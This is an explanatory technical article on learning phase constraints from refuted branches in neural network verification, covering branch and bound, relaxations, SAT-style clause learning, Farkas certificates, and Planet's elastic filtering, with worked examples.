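# Learning constraints on neuron activations from failed branches in neural network verification

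## Verification as a search over neuron phases

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in some region, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Given enough time, a *complete* verifier always either proves the property or finds an input that violates it. Complete verifiers split the problem into cases and refute them one by one, and most discard each case once they have refuted it. Since 2017, several research groups have tried to extract from a refuted case a constraint on the network's neurons that rules out other cases as well. The idea comes from linear programming and from SAT solvers, which are programs for Boolean logic problems.

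Verification is limited to properties that people can write down, such as particular things a network should never do. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat, so nobody can prove that a network does so correctly.

### Networks, phases and queries

A feed-forward network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result. The activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Write z for the neuron's input and h for its output. The neuron then has two *phases*. In the active phase z ≥ 0 and h = z; in the inactive phase z ≤ 0 and h = 0. (At z = 0 both descriptions hold, which does no harm.)

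A *verification query* consists of an input region and a set of undesired outputs, both usually described by linear inequalities. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) phrase the question as whether some input in the region produces an undesired output. SAT means that such a counterexample exists. UNSAT, the desired answer, means that none exists.

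In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied queries of this kind to 45 prototype networks for an aircraft collision avoidance system. One query's input region contains every situation in which the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while one's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. The undesired outputs are those in which the score for the advisory "clear of conflict" exceeds 1,500.

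The most common property is *local robustness*. The inputs are all images made by changing each pixel of a correctly classified image by at most ε, and the undesired outputs are those in which some other label scores at least as high as the correct one. This condition is a disjunction over the rival labels, which a verifier can handle by running one query per label. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) instead adds layers to the end of the network that combine the comparisons into a single output, which is positive over the whole input region exactly when the property holds. The verifier then only has to check whether the minimum of that output is above zero.

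### Why the phases are the hard part

If the phase of every neuron is known, each ReLU reduces to linear constraints, either z ≥ 0 and h = z (active) or z ≤ 0 and h = 0 (inactive). The whole query then becomes a linear program, which means checking whether any point satisfies a set of linear constraints. This can be done in polynomial time.

Nobody knows the phases beforehand, though. Some are easy to settle, because the possible values of z over a small input region may all lie on one side of zero. A neuron is *unstable* if its computed bounds allow both signs, and n unstable neurons give up to 2^n combinations of phases. Each collision avoidance network has 300 ReLUs, so there could be as many as 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues report that general-purpose solvers that enumerate the cases could handle only very small networks.

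This is probably unavoidable in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete: a short certificate is enough to check a "yes" answer quickly, and every other problem with this property can be translated into it. Katz and colleagues argued that such a translation exists by building logical operations out of neurons. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) computes an "or", since it equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up n such expressions, with the sum required to equal n, can encode any Boolean formula of the standard hard type.

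Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in this proof and repaired them. The original proof used the counterexample input as the certificate for a "yes" answer, but did not show that such an input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of phases as the certificate, which can be checked by solving a linear program. It follows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, however large the rest of the network is. The problem remains hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. The difficulty therefore lies in choosing the phases, and the search has to organise that choice.

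### Branch and bound

A small example network has one input x between −4 and 4, two hidden neurons with inputs z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 2, and the output y = h₂ − h₁. The undesired outputs are y ≤ −2.5. A plot of the function shows that y is 0 up to x = 0, falls to −2 at x = 2 and stays there, so it never reaches −2.5. A verifier must prove this without the plot.

*Branch and bound* keeps a list of subproblems, which at the start holds only the original query with no phases chosen. Bunel and colleagues showed that several earlier verifiers are special cases of one loop:

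1. Take a subproblem from the list.
2. Relax it: replace every unstable neuron by linear constraints that contain all of its true behaviour and perhaps some false behaviour.
3. Compute a lower bound on the output under the relaxed constraints.
4. If the bound excludes every undesired output, discard the subproblem as UNSAT. If a real counterexample turns up along the way, stop and answer SAT.
5. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and put two new subproblems on the list, one for each phase.

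When the list is empty, the answer to the query is UNSAT. The phases chosen on the way from the original query to a subproblem form its *decision trail*. The loop always ends if step 3 accounts for the chosen phases, because a subproblem with no unstable neurons left has an exact linear description.

The usual relaxation in step 2 is the *triangle*, which Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, used as part of a linear approximation of the whole network. Suppose the verifier knows that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l < 0 < u. It then replaces h = max(0, z) by three inequalities:

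- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The graph of a ReLU between l and u is a bent line. The three inequalities define the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which has the bent line as two of its sides. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this triangle is the best convex relaxation of a single ReLU taken on its own. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the triangle allows anything up to −ul/(u − l). Tighter bounds therefore make the triangle thinner, and fixing the phase reduces it to one of its sides.

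In the small network, the first neuron has l = −4 and u = 4, so the triangle allows h₁ up to (x + 4)/2. The lowest output under the relaxed constraints is −3, at x = 2, where h₁ may be 3 instead of its true value 2. Since −3 is below −2.5, the verifier can conclude nothing and splits the first neuron. With the neuron inactive, h₁ = 0 and y = h₂ ≥ 0, so that case is UNSAT. With the neuron active, h₁ = x and y ≥ max(0, x − 2) − x ≥ −2, so that case is UNSAT too. The search ends without splitting the second neuron.

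### Two ways to compute a bound

A linear programming solver finds the exact minimum over the relaxed constraints, and it handles the phases on the decision trail like any other inequality. This is slow, because the triangles need bounds l and u for every neuron, and getting the tightest bounds means solving two more linear programs per neuron, layer by layer. Salman and colleagues spent more than 22 CPU-years computing exact optima of this kind.

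*Bound propagation* does without the solver. It keeps one straight line above each unstable ReLU and one below, substitutes these lines backwards from the output to the input, and ends with a single linear function of the input, whose minimum over a box is easy to read off. In the small network the upper line for h₁ is (x + 4)/2. The lower line for h₂ is α(x − 2), where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. Substitution gives

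y ≥ (α − ½)x − 2 − 2α.

Over −4 ≤ x ≤ 4 the minimum is −4 for α = 0 and −6 for α = 1. For α = ½ it is −3, which linear programming also gives. A good choice of slopes can thus make up much of the difference, and current verifiers find the slopes by gradient ascent. The whole computation consists of matrix operations that suit a graphics processor. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, report that it is a few orders of magnitude faster than a linear programming verifier, which is hard to run in parallel on such hardware.

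Plain bound propagation cannot use the phase constraints on the decision trail. Suppose the search on the small network had split the second neuron first. In the active case, propagation gives a lower bound of only −6, so the verifier also splits the first neuron and reaches the case "first inactive, second active". No input satisfies this case, since it would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 2. A linear programming solver detects the contradiction at once. Back-substitution instead turns the output into x − 2, minimises it over the whole interval and returns −6 again, with no neuron left to split. Wang and colleagues describe this failure, in which the verifier overlooks impossible cases and loses completeness unless it runs extra checks. They attach an adjustable multiplier to each split neuron to include its phase constraint in the propagated bound. On common benchmarks, the resulting branch and bound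 was up to three orders of magnitude faster than versions based on linear programming.

Solving the triangle relaxation exactly does not remove the need for splitting. On image classifiers, Salman and colleagues found that the exact solution certified only slightly larger perturbations than a fast approximate method, and the smallest perturbation an attack could find was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than those certified. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this limit with a tighter relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time, but a complete verifier still has to split on hard queries.

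### How a SAT solver learns from failure

SAT solvers do a similar search over yes-or-no choices and have a well-tested way of recording failures. A SAT solver takes a formula made of *clauses* and looks for truth values that satisfy every clause. Each clause is an "or" of *literals*, and a literal is a variable or its negation (¬). The formula below is shortened from an example in *CDCL*, a set of University of Washington course notes.

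- C1: ¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬d
- C2: ¬a ∨ ¬b ∨ c
- C3: ¬c ∨ ¬d
- C4: d ∨ e
- C5: ¬e ∨ f ∨ ¬g

The solver *decides* a value for some variable and then applies *unit propagation*, which makes the last literal of a clause true if all the others are false. Suppose the solver decides a, then g, then ¬f. The first two decisions force nothing, but the third forces a chain of further assignments.

| Decision level | Literal made true | Reason |
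|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | decision |
| 2 | g | decision |
| 3 | ¬f | decision |
| 3 | ¬e | C5, because of ¬f and g |
| 3 | d | C4, because of ¬e |
| 3 | ¬c | C3, because of d |
| 3 | b | C1, because of a and d |

Every literal in C2 is now false, which is called a *conflict*. A plain backtracking solver would undo the last decision, try f, and keep no record of the conflict.

A modern solver traces the conflict to its cause using the *implication graph*, which is defined by the right-hand column of the table and has an arrow from each literal to the literals it helped to force. The conflict came from a, b and ¬c; b came from a and d; ¬c came from d. So a and d together are enough to cause the conflict, and the solver adds the *learned clause* ¬a ∨ ¬d to the formula. This clause follows logically from C1, C2 and C3, so it removes no solution. Negating the three decisions would also have given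 a valid clause, ¬a ∨ ¬g ∨ f, but it excludes only 16 of the 128 possible assignments, while the learned clause excludes 32. The solver found the shorter clause by cutting the graph at d, the literal closest to the conflict that lies on every path from the latest decision to the conflict.

The solver then *backjumps* to level 1, the second-highest level in the learned clause, dropping the decision on g. Since a is still true there, the new clause immediately forces ¬d, C4 then forces e, and the search continues in a different region. The solver also occasionally *restarts*, dropping all decisions but keeping the learned clauses. According to Aalto University's course notes, *Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL) SAT solvers*, the purpose of restarts is to escape difficult parts of the search. The notes also explain that the loop ends because every conflict yields a new clause and a fixed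 set of variables allows only finitely many clauses. The full procedure is called *conflict-driven clause learning*, or CDCL.

### From Boolean variables to neurons

A SAT solver cannot reason about real numbers, so the *DPLL(T)* scheme pairs it with a *theory solver* that does the arithmetic. (DPLL is the older backtracking search without learning, T stands for "theory", and the version with learning is CDCL(T).) The SAT solver chooses truth values, and the theory solver checks whether the corresponding statements can all hold at once. If they cannot, the theory solver returns a set of conflicting choices, and the SAT solver treats the negation of that set as a violated clause.

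In this scheme, each neuron i has a Boolean variable rᵢ that is true if the neuron is active and false if it is inactive. The decision trail of branch and bound is a partial assignment to these variables. The theory solver receives the network's weights, the input region, the undesired outputs and the phases chosen so far, and uses a linear program or bound propagation to look for a contradiction.

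Unlike an ordinary SAT problem such as the five-clause formula, a verification query with linear constraints starts with no clauses linking one neuron's phase to another's. These links are only implicit in the arithmetic, so unit propagation cannot use them until they are derived and written as clauses. In the small network, for example, the second neuron cannot be active while the first is inactive, which gives the clause r₁ ∨ ¬r₂. With this clause, choosing "second active" forces "first active" without any arithmetic, so the search never reaches the impossible case that plain bound propagation failed to rule out.

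Ordinary branch and bound finds no such clauses. When Bunel and colleagues use it to compute a minimum, subproblems share only the lowest output found so far, which lets the verifier discard others sooner. For a yes-or-no query they fix that number at zero from the start, so a refuted subproblem passes no information to the others. If three of the thirty phases on a trail were enough for the refutation, the same three may occur together in many other subproblems, and the verifier refutes each of those from scratch. A refuted subproblem could supply a clause to the others, as in a SAT solver. But a SAT solver derives its clause from an implication graph, and a bound that falls on the right side of −2.5 comes with no such graph, so the verifier needs another way to identify which phases on the trail the bound required.

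## How a failed branch becomes a reusable constraint

If the bound proves a trail of k phases UNSAT, every counterexample must differ from the trail in at least one phase. The *naive clause* expresses this as an "or" of k literals, each the opposite of one phase on the trail. Because it includes every phase, it can be used even when the verifier can't identify which phases the refutation needed. The clause is always valid and takes no extra computation, but it rules out nothing new in the search that produced it.

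### The naive clause and the core inside it

Take a network with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and three hidden neurons with the inputs

- a = x₁ + x₂
- b = x₁ − x₂
- c = x₂

The neurons' outputs are A = ReLU(a), B = ReLU(b) and C = ReLU(c). The network's output is y = A + B + 0.1C, and it is undesired if y ≥ 2.2. The true maximum of y is 2.1, at x = (1, 1), so the query is UNSAT.

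Over the whole input region, a and b lie between −2 and 2, and c lies between −1 and 1. The triangle relaxation therefore allows A up to (a + 2)/2, B up to (b + 2)/2 and C up to (c + 1)/2. Under these constraints y can rise to 3.1, so the verifier has to split. Suppose it splits *c* first, then *a*, then *b*, and that every neuron it has not yet split keeps the triangle above. A linear programming solver then refutes six leaves of the search tree:

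| Leaf | Neuron *c* | Neuron *a* | Neuron *b* | Highest y under the relaxed constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | active | inactive | not split | 1.0 |
| 2 | active | active | inactive | 2.1 |
| 3 | active | active | active | 2.1 |
| 4 | inactive | inactive | not split | 2.0 |
| 5 | inactive | active | inactive | 0 |
| 6 | inactive | active | active | 2.0 |

The subproblems above these leaves have bounds between 2.5 and 3.1, so the verifier could not have stopped earlier. Splitting on *c* first was a poor choice because *c* contributes at most 0.1 to the output, but verifiers choose splits by rules of thumb and often make poor choices.

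Leaf 1 gives the naive clause "*c* inactive or *a* active". Leaves 2 and 3 have *a* active, and leaves 4 to 6 have *c* inactive, so all five already satisfy the clause. In every search tree, all other branches satisfy the naive clause from a refuted leaf. Any two branches separate at a split where they take opposite phases of the same neuron. The clause contains the opposite of the phase that the refuted branch took there, so the other branch satisfies it from that split onwards.

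Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, ran into this problem when they turned refuted subproblems into linear constraints. In their example, neurons 1 and 3 cannot both be inactive, but this doesn't help in the part of the tree where neuron 1 is already active. They note that the constraint could still help a search that restarts with a new tree, which might split neuron 3 first. Naive clauses can therefore be of some use after a restart or in a second query, but they are very weak. A clause with thirty literals excludes only one in 2³⁰ of the possible phase combinations, and each literal the verifier removes doubles that share.

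In the example, the verifier can try to refute leaf 1 again without the phase of *c*. With only "*a* inactive" fixed, A is 0 and

y ≤ (b + 2)/2 + 0.1(c + 1)/2 = 0.5x₁ − 0.45x₂ + 1.05.

The right-hand side has a maximum of 2.0 at x = (1, −1), which is still below 2.2. The single phase "*a* inactive" is therefore an *infeasible core* of the trail, and the learned clause is "*a* active". This clause also applies where *c* is inactive, so it removes leaf 4 before the search reaches it.

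The next refuted trail is leaf 2, with *c* active, *a* active and *b* inactive. "*b* inactive" alone is enough to refute it, since it gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.55x₂ + 1.05 ≤ 2.1, so the verifier learns "*b* active". Every counterexample must now have both *a* and *b* active. Then A + B = 2x₁, and y ≤ 2x₁ + 0.05x₂ + 0.05 ≤ 2.1 whether *c* is active or inactive. The verifier therefore proves the query UNSAT after three refutations instead of six.

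This count leaves out the extra bounds that the verifier computed to test whether it could drop a phase, and in such a small network they offset most of the saving. The saving is larger when there are more neurons like *c*. Suppose there are ten, with inputs between −1 and 1 and output weights that add up to 0.1, and the search splits all ten first. Without learning, the search could have 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 leaves. With learning, about twenty tests are enough to find the same two clauses, which again end the search after three refutations.

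### The Farkas lemma

Another way to find a core, besides testing phases one by one, is to use a linear programming solver's proof of the contradiction. The solver can return this proof as a list of multipliers, which show which constraints the proof used.

The underlying theorem is the Farkas lemma. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, state it in a form that suits verifiers, where every variable has a lower and an upper bound. Let V be the vector of all variables, l and u their bounds, and A·V = 0 the linear equations of the query. (This A is a matrix and has nothing to do with the neuron output above.) Exactly one of the following holds:

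- Some V between l and u satisfies A·V = 0.
- There is a vector w, with one multiplier per equation, such that wᵀ·A·V < 0 for every V between l and u.

It is easy to see why both cannot hold. A solution makes every row of A·V zero, so it also makes any weighted sum of the rows zero. To check whether the sum can be zero, collect its terms into d₁v₁ + … + dₙvₙ. Its highest possible value comes from putting each variable with a positive coefficient at its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient at its lower bound:

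Σ dⱼuⱼ (over dⱼ > 0) + Σ dⱼlⱼ (over dⱼ < 0).

If this number is negative, there is no solution. The harder half of the lemma is that a suitable w exists whenever the constraints have no solution. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, produces w as it runs, because it changes the equations only by adding multiples of them to each other.

Isac and colleagues give an example with two neurons, both set to active. The multipliers combine the equations into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − z₂ = 0, where x₁ ≥ 2, x₂ ≤ 1 and the second neuron's input z₂ is at least 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot be zero.

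Expressing each phase as a change of bounds helps connect the multipliers to phases. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) gives every ReLU an additional variable for the difference h − z between its output and its input, which is never negative. Making the neuron active sets the upper bound of this difference to 0, while making it inactive sets the upper bound of h to 0. The bounds of z change accordingly. The proof uses the upper bound of variable j if its coefficient dⱼ is positive and the lower bound if dⱼ is negative. If that bound comes from a decision, the decision goes into the clause. Nothing is added if the bound was already there at the root or if dⱼ is zero.

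Inequalities work the same way, as long as their multipliers are not negative. For leaf 1 of the example, the following multipliers are a certificate:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A ≤ 0 | 1 | *a* inactive |
| B ≤ (b + 2)/2 | 1 | triangle |
| C ≤ (c + 1)/2 | 0.1 | triangle |
| x₁ ≤ 1 | 0.5 | input region |
| −x₂ ≤ 1 | 0.45 | input region |
| −c ≤ 0 | 0 | *c* active |
| C − c ≤ 0 | 0 | *c* active |

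Multiplying each row by its multiplier and adding the results gives A + B + 0.1C ≤ 2.0, which contradicts y ≥ 2.2. Both constraints from *c* have multiplier zero, so the proof doesn't use the phase of *c*. This gives the clause "*a* active" without a second bound computation.

These certificates also take little extra time to produce. Isac and colleagues added them to Marabou, a verifier built around the simplex method, and ran it on the collision avoidance networks after switching off the parts that could not yet produce certificates. The running time rose by 5.7% on average. A separate program then checked more than 1.46 million refuted leaves from 113 UNSAT queries. It rejected the certificates of 77 leaves, probably because of rounding errors, and a slower but more exact solver confirmed that all 77 were UNSAT. Such failures are rare, but clause learning makes them more serious, because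 an incorrect clause can remove counterexamples anywhere in the tree, while an incorrect refutation in an ordinary search affects only one subproblem.

### Why minimal cores are expensive

The certificate in the table is only one of many for leaf 1, and a solver might well return a different one. A solver that looks for the highest value of y on this trail finds the bound 1.0, and its certificate is the following:

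- multiplier 1 for A ≤ 0 and for B ≤ (b + 2)/2
- multiplier 0.5 for a ≤ 0
- multiplier 0.9 for −c ≤ 0
- multiplier 0.1 for C − c ≤ 0

Now both *a* and *c* have non-zero multipliers, and the clause is the naive one again. The best bound provable without *c* is 2.0, so any proof of a bound below 2.0 must use *c*. The tightest bound can therefore be a bad source of clauses, because the solver uses additional phases to improve a bound that was already good enough.

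The upper bound of 1.0 on y is 1.2 below the required 2.2, so a verifier can weaken some constraints and still reach a contradiction. It keeps the multipliers and restores the limits that *c* had at the root. Then −c ≤ 0 becomes −c ≤ 1, which adds 0.9 to the bound, and C − c ≤ 0 becomes C − c ≤ 1, which adds 0.1. The new bound of 2.0 still contradicts y ≥ 2.2, so the verifier can drop *c* from the clause without calling the solver again.

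Witzig, Berthold and Heinz (2016), in *Experiments with Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, describe this trick for optimisation problems with integer variables. They report that the proofs often involve a large share of the variables, so it is worth loosening as many bounds as the contradiction allows. The trick cannot guarantee a minimal core, because it only tests whether one particular set of multipliers still proves the contradiction after a phase is removed. When that set fails, another might still work.

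The textbook way to get a minimal core is to remove the phases one at a time, solve the linear program again after each removal, and put the phase back if the contradiction has disappeared. This takes one solver call per phase, so a trail of thirty phases needs thirty linear programs for a single clause. A search may refute many thousands of trails. Methods that try to remove half of the phases at once save calls when the core is short. *Exploiting LP Infeasibility Certificates for Efficient and Trustworthy NN Verification*, a project outline from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, lists the computation needed to find small infeasible subsets as a major reason why clause learning is harder for networks than for SAT formulas.

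A minimal core is not always the smallest one. Suppose a trail contains phases p, q and r, where p alone gives a contradiction and q and r together give another. Both cores are minimal, and which one the verifier finds depends on the order of the tests.

Minimality also depends on the relaxation. In practice, a core is minimal if removing any phase leaves the relaxation without a contradiction. If the whole query is UNSAT, the exact minimal core of every trail is empty, because no phase is needed for a contradiction, but a verifier that could prove this directly would not need to search. In the example, the root relaxation allows y up to 3.1 and so gives no contradiction by itself, which means the core "*a* inactive" cannot be shortened. A looser method, such as bound propagation with badly chosen slopes, may fail to drop phases that linear programming can drop, and a tighter relaxation would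 shorten the clauses further.

### Two ways to misuse a learned clause

The verifier has proved "*a* active" only for inputs with y ≥ 2.2. Elsewhere *a* can be inactive, as it is at x = (−1, 0), where its input is −1. No input satisfies y ≥ 2.2, so the clause is vacuously true, as any other statement about such inputs would be. It is useful only because the verifier has not yet proved that no such inputs exist.

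The clause can become false when the query changes. If the undesired outputs start at 1.5 instead of 2.2, then x = (0.9, −1) is a counterexample with *a* inactive, since a = −0.1 and y = 1.9. Other clauses hold whatever outputs are undesired. In the one-input network with z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 2, for example, the clause "first neuron active or second neuron inactive" holds for every input. A certificate distinguishes these cases. If the multiplier on the undesired-output constraint is zero, the proof did not use that constraint, and the clause holds for the entire input region. The certificate for leaf 1 needs the constraint.

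The other mistake concerns bounds that the verifier tightens during the search. The worked example kept the root bounds everywhere, but many verifiers recompute the bounds of other neurons after a split, because tighter bounds make thinner triangles. For example, once *c* is active, x₂ is at least 0, so the maximum of b = x₁ − x₂ drops from 2 to 1.

Suppose again that the undesired outputs start at 1.5. On the trail "*c* active, *a* inactive", the verifier now has A = 0, B ≤ 1 and C ≤ 1, so y ≤ 1.1, which refutes the trail. The only phase that appears directly in this calculation is "*a* inactive", because nothing marks the bound B ≤ 1 as depending on *c*. If the verifier therefore drops *c*, it learns the clause "*a* active", which excludes the real counterexample at x = (0.9, −1). In a query where all counterexamples have *a* inactive, the verifier would then wrongly answer UNSAT.

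According to the source documentation of SCIP, a solver for optimisation with integer variables, if a constraint that led to the conflict holds only in part of the tree, the learned clause holds only in that part too. A verifier has two ways to get a clause that holds everywhere.

A verifier can drop a phase, recompute every bound that might have depended on it, and check that the contradiction is still there. Zhou and colleagues recompute the bound after dropping phases. They treat a zero multiplier only as a sign that a phase may be dispensable, because it shows that the phase did not contribute to the current bound but does not prove that the phase has no influence at all.

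The alternative is to keep track of where each bound came from. Isac and colleagues distinguish *ground bounds*, which come from the query or from a decision, from *dynamic bounds*, which the solver derives later. For each variable they store two vectors of multipliers, one explaining its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. When the solver derives a new bound from an equation, it takes the vectors of the bounds it used, weights them by the equation's coefficients and adds the multipliers for the equation itself. The resulting vector explains the new bound in terms of ground bounds alone. The solver therefore doesn't have to store a separate proof for each of the many thousands of tightenings in a run, most of which may be irrelevant. In the example with the threshold of 1.5, the vector for b ≤ 1 leads back to x₂ ≥ 0 and therefore to the decision on *c*, so that decision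 stays in the clause.

Some tightenings do not fit this scheme because they use the ReLU itself. For example, if a neuron's output is at most 5, then its input is also at most 5, but this may not follow from any combination of the linear equations. Isac and colleagues record such steps as *lemmas*, each with the rule it used and a proof of the bound it started from. To list every phase behind a refutation, a verifier must also trace these proofs back to decisions or the original query.

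### Earlier forms of the idea

Researchers working on other search problems have been learning from failed branches for much longer. In constraint programming, a *nogood* is a combination of assignments that cannot be part of any solution. In 1990, Dechter studied how a backtracking search can record nogoods at dead ends. *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) describes nogoods as a generalisation of the conflict clauses of SAT solvers.

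Mixed-integer programming resembles network verification more closely. It optimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Its solvers also use branch and bound and refute many subproblems with a linear relaxation. Witzig and colleagues credit three independent proposals with introducing conflict analysis to this field, including the nogood learning of Sandholm and Shields (2006).

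Achterberg (2005), in *Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming*, noted that solvers at the time discarded infeasible subproblems along with the information in them. His method builds on the implication graph used in SAT solvers. If a linear program caused the contradiction, there is no final clause to trace back from, so the trace starts from the variables with non-zero coefficients in the Farkas proof. In Witzig and colleagues' account of SCIP, the solver loosens these variables' bounds where it can and then follows the graph back to earlier decisions.

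On problems that had a solution, Achterberg needed 50% fewer subproblems, but the total time rose by 15%. On infeasible problems from chip verification, he needed 90% fewer subproblems and 60% less time. An UNSAT query is also infeasible, so the chip results look like the better guide. They may still be too optimistic for networks, because chips consist of logic gates, which give a SAT-style method plenty of Boolean structure from the start.

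Because the phase of a ReLU is binary, every conflict clause over phases can be written as a single linear inequality, which a verifier without a SAT solver can use as a cut. According to its documentation, SCIP can likewise write a conflict as one linear constraint if all variables involved are binary. When a mixed-integer solver branches on a variable with many possible values, or learns something about a continuous variable, the conflict is an "or" of bounds that no single linear inequality can express.

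Mixed-integer solvers can also keep the Farkas proof itself instead of turning it into a clause. For leaf 1, adding up only the constraints that hold everywhere gives

A ≥ 1.15 − 0.5x₁ + 0.45x₂

for every counterexample. The right-hand side is never below 0.2 in the input region, so this inequality forces *a* to be active and also requires its output to be at least 0.2, which is more than the clause provides. *A Status Report on Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Nonlinear Programming* (2019) gives the reason why such an inequality is valid throughout the tree: it is a non-negative combination of constraints that are themselves valid throughout the tree. For networks this requires that phases enter the linear program as changed bounds. If the verifier adds h = z as a new equation when it makes a neuron active, a proof that uses this equation holds only in that branch.

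*Cut-based Conflict Analysis in Mixed Integer Programming* (2024) adds that this kind of constraint needs no record of earlier bound changes, but it is available only if the linear relaxation was infeasible, not if propagation alone found the contradiction.

Witzig and colleagues compared the two kinds of constraint in SCIP. On problems they selected because the solver analysed many infeasible subproblems, using only the linear inequalities took 26% more time than using only conflict analysis in Achterberg's style. Using both took 17% less time and about 25% fewer subproblems. On a general benchmark, the combination saved only 2 to 3% of the time. They also note that SCIP can produce hundreds of thousands of conflicts in an hour. To limit storage, it deletes those that have not led to a deduction for a while, as SAT solvers do.

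*Abstract Conflict Driven Learning* (D'Silva, Haller and Kroening, 2013) presents a related method from software verification. It replaces the truth values of a SAT solver with elements of an *abstract domain*, such as an interval for each program variable. A decision narrows one interval, and propagation then narrows others. After a contradiction, the analysis looks for wider intervals that would still have led to it, and adds the constraint that no solution lies inside them. Splitting a ReLU is a special case of such a decision, in which the verifier cuts the neuron's input interval at zero.

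## Planet, which shrinks conflicts by linear programming

Ehlers built the verifier Planet in 2017 around the triangle relaxation. The existing SAT solver Minisat runs the search, and a linear program checks the phases Minisat chooses. If the linear program has no solution, Planet solves a few more to find which phases caused the contradiction, then gives Minisat a clause containing only those phases.

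### How the two solvers share the work

Ehlers wanted to handle max-pooling nodes as well as ReLUs because many image networks used max-pooling. A max-pooling node outputs the largest of its inputs, so its phase specifies which input it passes on. Planet gives Minisat two Boolean variables for each ReLU, one per phase, and one variable for each input of a max-pooling node. The initial clauses require every node to have exactly one phase.

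Before the search starts, Planet computes rough bounds for the triangles with interval arithmetic. It then solves two linear programs per node to tighten the bounds, rebuilds the triangles, and repeats both steps until the bounds hardly change. These linear programs include the constraint on the undesired outputs, which tightens the bounds further but may make the learned clauses valid only for this query.

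The search is then a loop:

1. Minisat applies unit propagation, and if a clause is violated it learns and backtracks as usual.
2. Planet propagates bounds through the network to see whether the chosen phases force others. If they do, it passes these to Minisat as new clauses and returns to step 1.
3. Once nothing more follows, a linear programming solver checks whether the relaxation still has a solution with the phases on the trail.
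4. If it has none, Planet derives a conflict clause and returns to step 1.
5. If it has one and every node has a phase, the answer is SAT, because the linear program is then exact. Otherwise Minisat chooses another phase.

The answer is UNSAT when no assignment satisfies all the clauses.

Step 2 is the arithmetic counterpart of unit propagation on clauses. Suppose a max-pooling node receives the outputs of two ReLUs, r and s, where the output of r is between 0 and 1.5 and that of s is between 0.1 and 2. If Minisat makes r inactive, its output is 0, so the max-pooling node must pass on the output of s. Step 2 takes time proportional to the size of the network, far less than solving a linear program.

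Planet also learns from linear programs that have a solution. It looks for a solution in which the outputs of the undecided ReLUs are as small as possible. If they cannot all be zero, at least one of these neurons has to be active, and Planet adds a clause to that effect. The clause holds only under the current trail, so it has to include the opposite of every phase on the trail and is about as weak as a naive clause. The solution itself is often more useful, because many of the undecided neurons usually have exactly the output that a real ReLU would have. Planet records that their phases are compatible with the trail, and if Minisat later picks some of those phases, Planet can skip the linear program.

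### Elastic filtering

Chinneck and Dravnieks published elastic filtering in 1991, in *Locating Minimal Infeasible Constraint Sets in Linear Programs*. They wanted to help people who had written a large linear model, found that it had no solution and could not see why. Planet uses the method to look for an infeasible core of the trail:

1. Give each phase on the trail a *slack variable* s ≥ 0, which measures how far a solution violates that phase. All other constraints stay strict.
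2. Find the solution with the smallest weighted sum of slacks.
3. Fix the largest slack at 0, so that all later solutions must respect that phase.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is no solution. The phases fixed in step 3 are then contradictory by themselves, and the clause consists of their opposites.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey with example code, gives the constraints with slack s. An inactive neuron has h = s and z ≤ s, and an active one has h = z + s and z + s ≥ 0. Setting s = 0 gives the ordinary constraints for the two phases.

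Leaf 1 of the three-neuron example had the trail "*c* active, *a* inactive", and the undesired outputs were y ≥ 2.2. With all weights equal to 1, the smallest sum of slacks is 0.8, at x = (0.8, 0). Here A is 0.8 instead of 0, the triangle allows B = 1.4, and y just reaches 2.2. All of the slack is on *a*, so the filter fixes "*a* inactive" and solves again. This time there is no solution, because y is at most 2.0 whatever the phase of *c*. This produces the clause "*a* active" after two solver calls. The certificate for the tightest bound on this leaf also used *c*, whereas the filter only minimises violations.

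Each round fixes one phase, so a clause with m literals takes m + 1 linear programs, and only the last has no solution. On a trail of thirty phases with a core of three, the filter could need as few as four linear programs, while removing the phases one at a time takes thirty. If the core contains nearly all thirty phases, the filter has no advantage.

*Feasibility and Infeasibility in Optimization* (Chinneck, 2007) describes the original version, which fixes every non-zero slack in each round, not just the largest. The members of a core cannot all hold at once, so each round fixes at least one more of them until the whole core is fixed. The number of solver calls is therefore at most one more than the size of the smallest core. Planet's version loses this guarantee because the largest slack may belong to a phase outside the smallest core. But it fixes fewer phases per round, so it has fewer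 chances to pick up unnecessary ones.

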